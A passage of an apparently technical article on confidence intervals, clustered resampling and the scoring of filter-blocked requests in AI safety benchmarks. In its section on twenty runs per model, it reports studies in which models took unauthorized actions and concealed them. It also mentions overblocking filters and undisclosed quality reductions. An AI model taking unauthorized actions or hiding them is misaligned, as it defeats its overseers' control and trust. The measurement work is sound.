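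Later work also supports using the Wilson interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 with success rates from 50% to 95%. At high success rates and sample sizes below 50, the normal interval's coverage was often under 90% and sometimes 60% or less. When the true rate was 95%, the percentile bootstrap rarely reached its nominal coverage. BCa did better but was still unreliable with small samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared interval methods on simulated and real evaluation data. For 0-or-1 labels, Wilson and the Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior scored best on a measure that combines coverage and width, and the paper's software uses Wilson by default.

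Anglin also proposes repairing the bootstrap by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling. For 0 failures in 20 runs, this gives 22 labels, one of them a failure, and the percentile interval becomes 0% to 13.6%. In Anglin's simulations, this version had coverage of at least 95% for every success rate and sample size shown, with intervals no wider than BCa's. It has no clear advantage over Wilson for a plain failure rate, but it is more useful for scores like F1 that have no simple interval formula.

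An interval can have good coverage and still be too wide to be informative. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, the Wilson interval kept close to 95% coverage even with a single run per test configuration. But after a single run without a failure, the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0% to 79%.

### Guaranteed coverage and width

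None of the success rates that Anglin or Bowyer and colleagues held fixed corresponds to a failure rate below 5%, and in the main simulation by Bowyer and colleagues only about one true rate in a hundred was below 1%. Many safety tests are in that range. Coverage there is easy to calculate exactly. For a model with a true failure rate of 1% and a test of 100 independent prompts, one lists the possible failure counts, checks which of them give an interval containing 1%, and adds up their binomial probabilities:

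| Method | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal | 63% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 63% |
| Wilson | 92% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 92% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 98% |

The normal and bootstrap intervals miss the true rate mainly because 37% of such tests have no failures, which makes the interval 0% to 0%. These misses all understate the risk. The Wilson interval misses when a test produces three or more failures, because the whole interval then lies above 1% and makes the model look somewhat worse than it is. In a safety report, overstating the risk is preferable to understating it.

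Clopper-Pearson is the only one of these methods with coverage of at least 95% for every true rate, provided the runs are independent. Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but varies with the true rate. With 20 runs, it drops to about 84% when the true rate is just under 0.9%, because a single failure is then enough to put the whole interval above the true rate. Clopper-Pearson intervals are moderately wider. For 19 failures in 20 runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval is about 25 percentage points wide and Wilson's is about 23.

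For a chart of many models, Wilson seems the better default, since readers will look at the bars together and average coverage should therefore be near 95%. Clopper-Pearson makes more sense when a developer wants to claim that a failure rate is below some limit and someone will rely on that claim. With zero failures, the choice hardly matters, and above about 50 runs Wilson's upper limit is slightly higher than Clopper-Pearson's.

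For evaluations with "a large number of questions", Miller advised using normal standard errors instead of the bootstrap for plain averages. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal interval works when its assumptions hold, but object that it's hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough. The better methods are about as easy to run and no worse on large tests, so they see little reason to risk using the normal interval. They deliberately kept the phrase "fewer than a few hundred datapoints" in their full title vague because they don't think a fixed cutoff exists.

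For safety scores, the number of failures is a better guide to whether normal and bootstrap intervals are reliable than the number of prompts. GPT-5.6-Sol's 103 failures in 480 prompts give a Wilson interval of 18.0% to 25.3% and a normal interval of 17.8% to 25.1%. Miller's advice is fine there, apart from the question of related prompts. But on a test of 1,000 prompts, which most evaluators would call large, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have no failures 37% of the time. Normal and bootstrap intervals would then contain only zero and miss the true rate, so their coverage would be at most 63%.

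### Twenty runs per model

Lynch and colleagues used Wilson intervals for their 20-run results. Each run was a complete simulation of one fixed scenario, and a language model graded the transcript. The interval therefore applies only to a model's failure rate in that scenario, and the researchers had searched for and refined their scenarios to bring out failures. As Lynch and colleagues note, the interval also doesn't account for the grader's mistakes.

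Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest count in one test, taking unauthorized action in 19 of 20 runs. In the Wilson formula, p̂ is 0.95, z²/2n is 0.096 and 1 + z²/n is 1.192. The centre is (0.95 + 0.096)/1.192 = 87.7%, the half-width is 11.4 points, and the interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. Even at the lower end, the model would act this way in most runs of the scenario. It also concealed what it had done in 11 of the 20 runs, and the interval for that count is much wider, from 34% to 74%.

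Lynch and colleagues write that twenty runs can show that a behaviour recurs but are "not enough to rank models by rate". For example, in another of their tests, DeepSeek V4 failed in 20 of 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, and GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in 17 each. A model with a true failure rate of 90% would fail in 16 to 20 of 20 runs about 96% of the time, so all four could easily have the same rate. The test does separate DeepSeek V4 (Wilson interval 83.9% to 100%) from Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0% to 16.1%). A bootstrap would have given both models error bars of zero length, making the two most extreme results look the most certain.

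The study describes its error bars as showing how much the rate could move if the researchers drew another 20 runs. This slightly overstates what the bars cover. A confidence interval is meant to contain the true rate, and a second batch of runs would add its own random error. In large samples, the rate from a repeat of the same size falls inside the first 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

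Pooling runs across models can lower the upper limit on a failure rate when no failures are observed, but the limit then applies to the models' average rate. Ten of the models in the study never concealed an unauthorized action in a total of 200 runs of that scenario. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit for 0 of 200 is 1.8%, far below the 16.8% for any one model. The pooled limit holds even if the models' rates differ, because for a given average, 200 runs without concealment are most likely when all the rates are equal. But one model could still have a rate of 15% if the other nine were at zero.

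Lynch and colleagues used the bootstrap in an experiment on language models as graders, with 90 calls for each model and condition. One model made 1 error in 90 calls, a rate of 1.1%. A percentile bootstrap over single calls would give an interval of 0% to 3.3%, while the Wilson interval is 0.2% to 6.0%. The Wilson upper limit is nearly twice as high, but neither interval would change the finding that some other models had error rates above 80%.

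All the binomial intervals here assume that runs are independent and share one failure rate. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found that results of repeated evaluations often vary more than this assumption predicts, especially for agents. Their model adds a parameter for how much the success probability varies, and it fitted results from a mathematics competition and a test of tool-using agents much better than the binomial model did. With such variation, even a Clopper-Pearson interval loses its coverage guarantee and can be too narrow.

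## What to resample when observations are related

The interval formulas and the ordinary bootstrap both assume that responses are independent, but many safety tests break this assumption. Evaluators write many wordings of one scenario, send one prompt several times, or have several models grade one transcript, and the labels within such a group tend to agree. A model that refuses a request in one wording will probably refuse it in another, so the second refusal adds little information.

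In the extreme case, a model would fail on either all 20 prompts of a BioDisclose scenario or none. The 480 labels would then provide only as much information as 24 independent observations, and the simple formula would understate the standard error by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, comes close to this extreme. It has 225 vignettes with 30 runs of each, and at temperature zero the runs of one vignette hardly differ. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would understate the standard errors by a factor of about √30, or 5.5.

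### Drawing whole scenarios

The cluster bootstrap draws whole groups of related observations, called clusters. Whatever gets drawn is the resampling unit. Zhu and colleagues used the scenario:

1. Draw 24 scenarios at random, with replacement, from the 24 in the benchmark.
2. Take all 20 labels from each drawn scenario. A scenario drawn twice contributes its labels twice.
3. Compute the failure rate over the resulting 480 labels.
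4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

In step 2, code that identifies scenarios by name can wrongly merge the two copies of a scenario into one. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) avoids this by giving each drawn copy a new identifier.

The method needs no estimate of how strongly the prompts in a scenario are related, because each drawn scenario keeps its observed pattern of labels. It assumes that the scenarios are independent. For GPT-5.6-Sol, it gives an interval of 13.8% to 29.6%, about twice as wide as the simple interval. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests language models as a defence against AI-generated social engineering, uses the same procedure with 20 families of scenarios.

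For a plain failure rate, a formula again does equally well. BioDisclose's clusters are all the same size, so the overall failure rate p̂ is the average of the G = 24 scenario rates r₁, …, r₂₄. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends then reduces almost exactly to

SE = √(Σ(r_c − p̂)²) / G,

which is also the bootstrap standard error, apart from simulation noise.

Miller had already shown how much accounting for clustering can increase a standard error. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 and the naive one 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

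### How much the related prompts are worth

The design effect is the variance of a score with clustering divided by the variance it would have if all observations were independent. Suppose each cluster has m labels with variance σ², and any two labels in a cluster have correlation ρ. The sum of the labels in a cluster has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the cluster's average, and dividing again by the number of clusters, G, gives the variance of the score:

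Var = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ], where n = Gm.

The term in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. With 25 prompts per cluster and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of n.

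Zhu and colleagues don't report design effects, but readers can calculate them from the interval widths. GPT-5.6-Sol's clustered interval is 15.8 points wide, and its simple interval is 7.35 points wide. The design effect is therefore (15.8/7.35)² ≈ 4.6, and the effective sample size is 480/4.6 ≈ 104.

| System | Clustered 95% interval | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1% to 16.7% | 6.9 | 69 |
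| GPT-5.6-Sol | 13.8% to 29.6% | 4.6 | 104 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8% to 49.0% | 7.9 | 61 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% to 54.6% | 1.6 | 301 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 54.6% to 73.1% | 4.6 | 103 |

The same 480 prompts give an effective sample size five times as large for DeepSeek as for Gemini. DeepSeek's failure rate was similar in nearly all six areas of biomedical risk, ranging from 39% to 56%, while Gemini's ranged from 18% to 60%. An evaluator therefore can't apply one model's design effect to another. The design effect also varies between benchmarks. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six related comparisons, and resampling whole groups made its intervals only 11% to 27% wider.

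The design effect also helps in planning a test. GPT-5.6-Sol's design effect of 4.6 implies a correlation of about 0.19 between prompts in the same scenario. With 24 scenarios, the effective sample size could never exceed 24/0.19, or about 126, however many wordings the experts added. If they had spread the 480 prompts over 96 scenarios, with five prompts each, and the correlation had stayed the same, the effective sample size would have been about 270.

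### Too few clusters

The cluster bootstrap still gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. With 24 scenarios, it computes the variance of the scenario rates by dividing the sum of their squared deviations by 24, while an unbiased estimate would divide by 23. Hesterberg calls this "narrowness bias", and it makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(23/24), or about 2%. The percentile interval also extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, which is right only if the standard error is known. When the standard error is estimated from 24 clusters, the interval should extend 2.07, the value from the t-distribution with 23 degrees of freedom. Together, the two effects make the interval about 7% too narrow, and a nominal 95% interval has coverage of roughly 93% if the scenario rates are close to normally distributed. The interval is about 18% too narrow with 10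 clusters and 37% too narrow with five.

The simplest correction is a t interval, p̂ ± 2.07 × √(24/23) × the bootstrap standard error. For GPT-5.6-Sol, this gives about 12.9% to 30.0%. Hesterberg's "expanded percentile interval" makes the same correction by using more extreme percentiles, the 1.7th and 98.3rd for 24 clusters. It keeps the bootstrap distribution's asymmetry, so it seems better for low failure rates.

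Neither correction helps much if a few scenarios produce most of the failures. Claude Sonnet 5 had no failures in three of BioDisclose's six areas, so at least 12 of its 24 scenario failure rates are zero. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, warns that no number of clusters is always enough, because standard methods can be fairly reliable with 20 similar clusters and unreliable with 200 very different ones, especially if one cluster is much larger than the rest. BioDisclose's clusters are equal in size, so it avoids that last problem.

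The guide recommends the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every resample and randomly flips the signs of the clusters' deviations from the fitted model. Gafarov and Ura (2026) explain in *Refined Cluster Robust Inference* that drawing whole clusters can work badly in regressions because some resamples contain too little variation in the explanatory variables. This problem doesn't arise for a plain failure rate with clusters of equal size. Gafarov and Ura also found that the wild cluster bootstrap loses accuracy when the data are skewed, and they propose a formula that did better in simulations with as few as 10 clusters.

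*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence* shows that the cluster bootstrap can be unstable in a regression when failures are rare. The study had 20 items with 84 responses each. For an effect on harmful responses, a large-sample test gave p = 0.025, but the cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18, because a few resamples contained almost no variation in harmful responses and had unstable standard errors. The study reports 0.025 as its main result, which seems generous, since large-sample tests are also doubtful with 20 clusters.

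If no prompt fails, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of 0% to 0%, like the ordinary bootstrap, and we can't estimate from the data how strongly the prompts are related. For 480 independent prompts, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit would be 0.8%. If all prompts in a scenario always passed or failed together, it would be 14.2%, the limit for 24 observations. The 14.2% limit is valid for any correlation within scenarios, but it's very cautious.

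### Scenarios or areas

BioDisclose's scenarios are also grouped, with four in each area. GPT-5.6-Sol failed on none of the 80 prompts in one area and on 37 of 80 in another. The published counts and interval imply that differences between areas account for about 80% of the variance between its scenario rates, so the choice of resampling unit matters a great deal:

| What the evaluator resamples | Approximate standard error |
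|---|---|
| Single prompts | 1.9 points |
| Four scenarios within each area | 2.1 points |
| 24 scenarios from all areas together | 4.1 points |
| Whole areas | 7.9 points |

The last three figures include the correction for narrowness bias. The correction is larger when an evaluator resamples within areas, because it then depends on the number of scenarios in each area, which is four, rather than the total of 24. Hesterberg, while teaching a class for a British government department, encountered a survey with only two people in each group, which made the bootstrap standard error too small by a factor of √(1/2).

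Zhu and colleagues resampled scenarios from all areas together, but the design fixed four scenarios per area. If the goal is to estimate the average failure rate over these six areas, resampling within each area follows the design more closely, and the published interval for GPT-5.6-Sol is probably wider than necessary. For a claim about biomedical misuse in general, the published interval is too narrow because the areas are themselves a sample, and six areas are too few to support a useful interval.

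### Repeated runs of one prompt

When an evaluator sends each prompt several times, the prompt is a cluster and its responses are the members. The evaluator should draw prompts with all their responses, or whole scenarios if the prompts belong to scenarios. Indeed, the job-search company, tested this advice in a simulation published in July 2026. It simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% and compared five resampling schemes over 2,000 trials. The table gives the results for 200 inputs, with five runs of each in every scheme except the first:

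| Scheme | Each bootstrap sample contains | Coverage | Width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | Drawn inputs, each with its only run | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Single draw | Drawn inputs, each with one of its five runs | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Cluster | Drawn inputs, each with all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Hierarchical | Drawn inputs, each with five runs redrawn from its own | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Majority | Drawn inputs, each with its most common label | 0.0% | 8.9 |

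The single-draw interval is too wide because it describes the uncertainty of a score from one run per input, while the actual score averages five runs per input. The hierarchical scheme counts the randomness of responses almost twice, because that randomness already affects each input's average and redrawing the runs adds it again.

The majority scheme fails because it changes the quantity being estimated. If a model gives the right answer 70% of the time on every input, the majority of three runs is right 78% of the time. The same mistake would make a model that fails 30% of the time on every prompt look safer than it is. Its measured failure rate would be about 22% using the majority of three responses, and 16% using five.

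Indeed's simulation was an easy test for the cluster bootstrap because it had at least 100 clusters and the correlation between runs of the same input was only about 0.025. The results support resampling whole clusters, but they don't show that 24 scenarios are enough.

Repeated runs narrow the interval only up to a point. For independent prompts, let ρ now be the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. With K runs per prompt, the interval's width relative to a single run is

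√((1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K),

which can't fall below √ρ. Indeed estimated ρ on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for the difference in accuracy between two ways of prompting. The estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.89, depending on the model and subject. Five runs roughly halved the interval at the low end and narrowed it by only 3% at the high end. Indeed suggests starting with three to five runs and using them to estimate ρ.

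More runs would barely narrow the interval for GPT-5.6-Sol's score on BioDisclose. If 4.3% of the labels flipped between runs, response randomness would account for about 3% of the score's clustered variance, and unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 1% to 2%. Even if response randomness made up half the variance of each label, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by less than 6%. Wang's higher estimates for response randomness do not account for clustering.

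Evaluators also need to count failures in the same unit as the total. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts with at least one response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact interval for 4 of 328 is 0.33% to 3.09%, which applies to the share of prompts flagged when each is sampled five times. Users receive single responses, but the failure rate over all 1,640 responses can't be calculated because the card doesn't include the number of harmful ones.

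### Several auditors and judges

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has a more complicated structure. Petri is an open-source tool in which an "auditor" model follows a short seed instruction to hold a simulated conversation with the model under test, and "judge" models score the transcript. Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per tested model on each measure.

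The 1,086 scores are not independent, because three judges who read the same transcript see the same behaviour, and two auditors with the same seed instruction set up similar situations. If the six scores for each seed agreed perfectly, treating all 1,086 as independent would make the error bars too short by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. With a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be about 1.9 and the effective sample size would be 310. Anthropic labels the error bars "95% confidence intervals" but doesn't state how it calculated them or which unit it resampled, so readers can't tell whether the error bars are too short for this reason.

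The natural unit to resample is the seed instruction, together with its six scores. The resulting interval would still apply only to these two auditors and three judges, because every resample would include all of them. Petri's design is crossed, meaning the same auditors and judges appear with every seed, so a full treatment would resample them too. But there are far too few of them for that, and resampling can't reveal a bias that the judges share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) has a similar structure, with 53 "runners" that share a set of cases. It resamples runners and then cases within each runner, and acknowledges that this isn't a full crossed resample.

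Describing the resampling unit takes only a sentence or two. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) compares the sources cited by four AI search services. It reports resampling whole prompts, each with all its comparisons between services, and adds that 15 prompts can't support claims about search in general. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language model training, had only three or four groups of sentence templates in each setting, so it reports intervals from two resampling units and treats neither as the sole measure of uncertainty. Such reporting is rare in safety documents. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on frontier models and found none that reported how the observations behind a harm rate were related.

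## What a blocked request is and how benchmarks score it

On BioDisclose, the provider's filters blocked 93 of the 480 requests to GPT-5.6-Sol (19.4%), so those requests had no response to grade. Zhu and colleagues scored all 93 as safe (0). They saw no blocks on the other four systems. The bootstrap resamples these zeros like any other labels, so the error bar doesn't reflect the choice to count blocked requests as safe.

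A blocked request is one that the provider's filter stops, so no normal model response comes back. In a refusal, the model itself writes a reply declining the request. A request can also go unanswered for technical reasons, such as an overloaded server. Evaluators have to use the data the API returns to tell these cases apart, and each provider formats that data differently.

### What the evaluator receives

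A request to a commercial API typically passes through an input filter, the model and an output filter. Web servers report the outcome with a status code. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s usually mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a server fault. The table summarizes what happens to blocked requests according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, Google's *Safety settings* and *Safety and content filters*, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, and Microsoft's Azure documentation.

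| Service | If a filter stops the prompt | If a filter stops the response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", no text | Same stop reason, sometimes after partial text |
| Gemini, Interactions API | Status 400, with a code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" | Status 400, code "safety", no text |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | A block reason in the prompt feedback | Finish reason such as "SAFETY", text deleted |
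| Azure | Status 400 | Finish reason "content_filter", normally no text |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity checks | Error code "cyber_policy" | Same code, sometimes partway through a response |

A refusal written by the model arrives as ordinary text, so a grader has to read it. Zhu and colleagues found that some responses begin by declining but then give technical details anyway, and BioDisclose grades these responses by the details. Anthropic's stop reason "refusal" marks a block by a classifier, a program that screens requests and responses, so an evaluator who counts refusals by that stop reason will miss the ones the model wrote.

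These differences in format can lead an evaluator to treat providers differently by accident. A script that grades every successful reply and drops every request that ends in an error would count Anthropic's blocks as safe, because they arrive with status 200 and no text, but exclude Google's blocks on the Interactions API, because they arrive as errors. Anthropic warns developers that monitoring error rates alone won't reveal its blocks. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* says that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, scores blocked responses by default but can raise an error instead. A blocked response that is scored typically gets zero and looks the same as a genuine failure of the task. On a safety test, a grader would probably label the same empty response safe.

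A block can come too late to keep all of the dangerous text from the user. Many APIs can stream a response, sending text as the model generates it. On Azure, a streamed response continues until the filter detects a problem, while a blocked response that isn't streamed normally contains no text. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output, which is sensible for an application, but someone looking for dangerous information would keep it. A safety benchmark should therefore grade any text that reached the user before the block. Zhu and colleagues score blocks as safe, arguing that they expose no biomedical answer, but this is true only when the user receives no text.

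Providers can also block an account. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access for one user or a whole organization after repeated suspicious activity. Its guidance on safety checks describes an "identifier blocked" error that a user then gets on all later GPT-5 requests. Even harmless prompts would fail after that, so these errors don't show how the filter treats a particular prompt. The score would also depend on the order of the prompts. Hundreds of dangerous requests from one account could well trigger such a block. The BioDisclose analysis gives the total number of blocks for GPT-5.6-Sol but not their timing, which would help rule out an account block.

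### Requests that another model answers

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers that screen prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI development. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in place of Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps. Through the API, flagged prompts got no answer unless the customer had switched on a fallback to another model. That fallback is still off by default.

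An evaluator can identify these substitutions if the provider discloses them. Anthropic's API names the model that produced each response, and Inspect records it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, evaluators had to search the logs for the switch because it appeared only in a separate entry. At first, Anthropic also reduced the quality of some of Fable 5's answers about training advanced language models and did not tell users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus 4.8 after a backlash.

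If a customer has enabled Anthropic's server-side fallback, one flagged prompt can send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. An evaluator who looks only for flagged turns would attribute those later responses to the wrong model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.3-Codex could also be rerouted, in their case to GPT-5.2, if automated systems flagged them as suspicious.

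### Technical failures and retries

Anthropic's *HTTP errors* lists 429 for a rate limit, 500 for an internal error and 529 for an overloaded service. Such failures are usually unrelated to the prompt's content, so the evaluator can resend the request and use the response as usual. If retries keep failing, the label is missing, and the evaluator should report how many are missing for each model. BioDisclose reports 2,400 outcomes for 2,400 requests and has no category for technical failures, so Zhu and colleagues presumably retried any that occurred.

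Some safety interventions look like technical failures. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that a check can delay a response or stop it from appearing. If the evaluator's software has a fixed time limit, it may record the delayed or missing response as a timeout. These timeouts would be concentrated on the most dangerous prompts, so excluding them would not remove prompts at random.

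The reverse also happens on Anthropic's API. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API returns the original block instead of an error. The evaluator sees a block even though the fallback model would have answered if it had been available. The reply also includes an extra field with a recommended model to try directly.

Retrying a blocked request until an answer comes back changes what the benchmark measures. If a filter had an independent 50% chance of blocking each attempt, it would block four attempts in a row only 6% of the time. By default, one of Inspect's built-in agents retries up to three times after a refusal. Retrying may be realistic for a persistent attacker, but the resulting failure rate isn't comparable with one based on single attempts.

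A length limit can also cut a response short. BioDisclose limited responses to 2,048 tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce. A response that reaches the limit may lack the end of a procedure and so count as detailed instead of complete. The finish reason shows when a response was cut off this way, which is neither a block nor a failure.

### System-level and model-level rates

How to score a block depends on the estimand. The system-level rate is the failure rate of the whole deployed service, filters included. The model-level rate is the failure rate the model would have if no filter stood in front of it. For a service that returns nothing when it blocks a request, let B be 1 if the filter blocks a prompt and 0 otherwise. Let Y be 1 if the model would give an unsafe response to that prompt without the filter, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over prompts,

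system-level rate = E[(1 − B)Y]

model-level rate = E[Y]

The difference, E[BY], is the share of prompts on which the filter prevented a failure. The evaluator knows B for every prompt but Y only for the prompts that the filter let through. This is enough to compute the system-level rate, because a blocked prompt contributes zero whatever Y is. The model-level rate also depends on Y for the blocked prompts.

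A company choosing a chatbot for its customers needs the system-level rate, as does a regulator who wants to know what the public can obtain from a service. The model-level rate matters to researchers comparing safety training methods, and to anyone worried that attackers will get around the filter. It is also more relevant to users whom the provider exempts from some safeguards, such as those in OpenAI's special access program for the life sciences. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs the model-level rate too, unless it adds a filter.

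The two rates can differ widely. Vals AI, a company that runs model benchmarks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. A biology safety test run through the API without a fallback would therefore give a system-level rate close to zero and reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves without its filters.

MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark, tests systems instead of models. It defines the system under test as the entire fixed workflow from receiving a prompt to producing a response, including any guardrails. If a provider changes anything that affects this workflow, AILuminate treats the result as a different system. By this definition, Fable 5 with and without a fallback are two systems, and a score no longer applies once the provider adjusts a filter.

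The settings matter for BioDisclose as well. Zhu and colleagues left the providers' safety settings unchanged, and Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore have had no blocks partly because of a setting that customers can change. Anthropic's current list of models with blocking classifiers includes Claude Sonnet 5.5 but not Claude Sonnet 5, the model in the benchmark. Even for systems without blocks, the score doesn't measure the model alone, because hidden instructions from the provider may influence the responses.

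### Rules for scoring blocks

Zhu and colleagues count a block as safe in their main analysis, which is the right rule for a system-level rate when the user receives nothing. A low score could then be due to either the model or the filter, so they also report the number of blocks. The rule also rewards a filter that blocks too much. According to Understanding AI, Fable 5's filters initially flagged the question "What is protein?", and a benchmark made up only of dangerous prompts can't detect such errors. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could do well on AILuminate without producing anything useful, though it considers this unlikely.

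Excluding blocked requests from the denominator keeps the filter's blocks from lowering the model's measured failure rate. *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company Ubicloud commissioned and published, excludes prompts blocked before they reach the model and reports them separately. There were three, all for Kimi K2.6. Zhu and colleagues use exclusion only as a check, and it raises GPT-5.6-Sol's failure rate from 21.5% to 26.6%. Exclusion gives the failure rate among requests that the filter let through, E[Y | B = 0]. This is not the system-level rate, and it equals the model-level rate only if the model would fail equally often on the prompts that the filter stopped.

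When one system's response to an item is missing, dropping that item for every system keeps the comparison on the same items. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models infer people's intentions from first-person video. It is not a safety benchmark, but it has the same problem of missing responses. In its main results, a missing prediction scores zero. In its controlled experiments, *EgoIntent* keeps only items with valid predictions in all the conditions being compared, and reports how many remain. On BioDisclose, the same approach would remove GPT-5.6-Sol's 93 blocked prompts from all five systems and leave 387. The comparison would then omit the prompts where the filter made a difference. Adding a sixth system with blocks of its own could also change the scores of the first five.

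A benchmark can score a block as an answer. *Harm or Humor* (Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues, 2026) asked models to classify jokes as harmful or safe, and treated empty responses caused by Gemini's content restrictions as the answer "harmful". A block therefore counts as correct on a harmful joke and wrong on a safe one. This rule attributes the filter's judgment to the model. It can only raise Gemini's measured detection rate on harmful jokes, so it can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro detected only 57.3% of the explicitly harmful English text jokes, compared with 90.4% for GPT-5.2. On a benchmark like BioDisclose, where the label describes the model's response, marking blocks as harmful would count every block as a failure.

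On capability tests, a block lowers the score instead of raising it, and evaluators scored Fable 5's blocked requests in several ways. Artificial Analysis, another benchmarking company, included the fallback answers from Opus 4.8 in a blended score. Vals AI published scores both with those answers and with every refusal counted as a failure. Its overall index barely changed, from 75.14% with the fallback to 74.92% without it, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, also reports results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself. The pass rate was 22.8% on those tasks and 22.0% overall, but the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

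The most direct way to get closer to a model-level rate is to turn filters off, which usually requires the provider's help. In a joint exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests (OpenAI, 2025). They wanted to study the models' tendencies, not to estimate how often harm would occur in real use. Because they relaxed only some safeguards, the others may still have affected the results.

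## How excluding blocked requests biases a comparison

Dropping blocked requests from a benchmark gives the model-level rate only if the model would have failed as often on those requests as on the rest. Evaluators can assume this without noticing, because dropping the requests can look neutral when nobody knows what the model would have written. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for Inspect, test items that end in an error normally get no score. An evaluator who sets Inspect to treat blocks as errors and to continue after errors will therefore exclude every blocked request.

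### The size of the bias

Let b be the share of prompts that the filter blocks and r the failure rate among the answered prompts. Let q be the failure rate that the blocked prompts would have had without the filter. If a blocked user receives nothing, then

system-level rate = (1 − b)r

model-level rate = (1 − b)r + bq

Excluding blocked requests gives r, the rate of unsafe responses among requests that were not blocked. If b is the share of requests blocked, r is higher than the system-level rate by br, so exclusion makes the service look less safe than it is. The model-level rate also depends on q, the rate at which the model would have responded unsafely to the blocked requests, and it differs from r by b(q − r). Exclusion therefore makes the model look safer than it is if q is greater than r, and less safe if q is smaller. The evaluator can observe b and r but not q.

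Suppose two providers deploy the same model, which fails on 5% of 80 ordinary prompts and 50% of 20 hard ones. That makes 4 + 10 = 14 failures in 100 prompts. Provider A's filter blocks all 20 hard prompts, and provider B has no filter.

| Failure rate | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks counted as safe | 4% | 14% |
| Blocks excluded | 5% | 14% |
| Model without any filter | 14% | 14% |

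The first row correctly compares the two services, and the last row the two models. Exclusion gives 5% against 14%, which is wrong for both comparisons. For the models, the error is 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.05), or 9 percentage points.

Excluding blocked requests also rewards providers for blocking the prompts on which their models do worst. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, avoids a similar problem by marking refusals and missing answers as wrong. Every model then has the same denominator, so none can raise its accuracy by not answering difficult questions. On a safety benchmark, counting blocked requests as safe also keeps the denominator fixed, but giving them all the same label, whether safe or unsafe, doesn't produce the model-level rate.

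Blocking a small share of requests can affect a score more when the score isn't a plain average. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a capability benchmark, counts a family of tasks as solved only if the model succeeds 16 times in a row. Blocks affected 1.9% of Claude Fable 5.1's attempts but lowered its score by 4.5 points. A safety score that counts a scenario as failed when any of its prompts fails would be similarly sensitive, because each blocked prompt could have been the one that failed.

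### Are blocked prompts harder?

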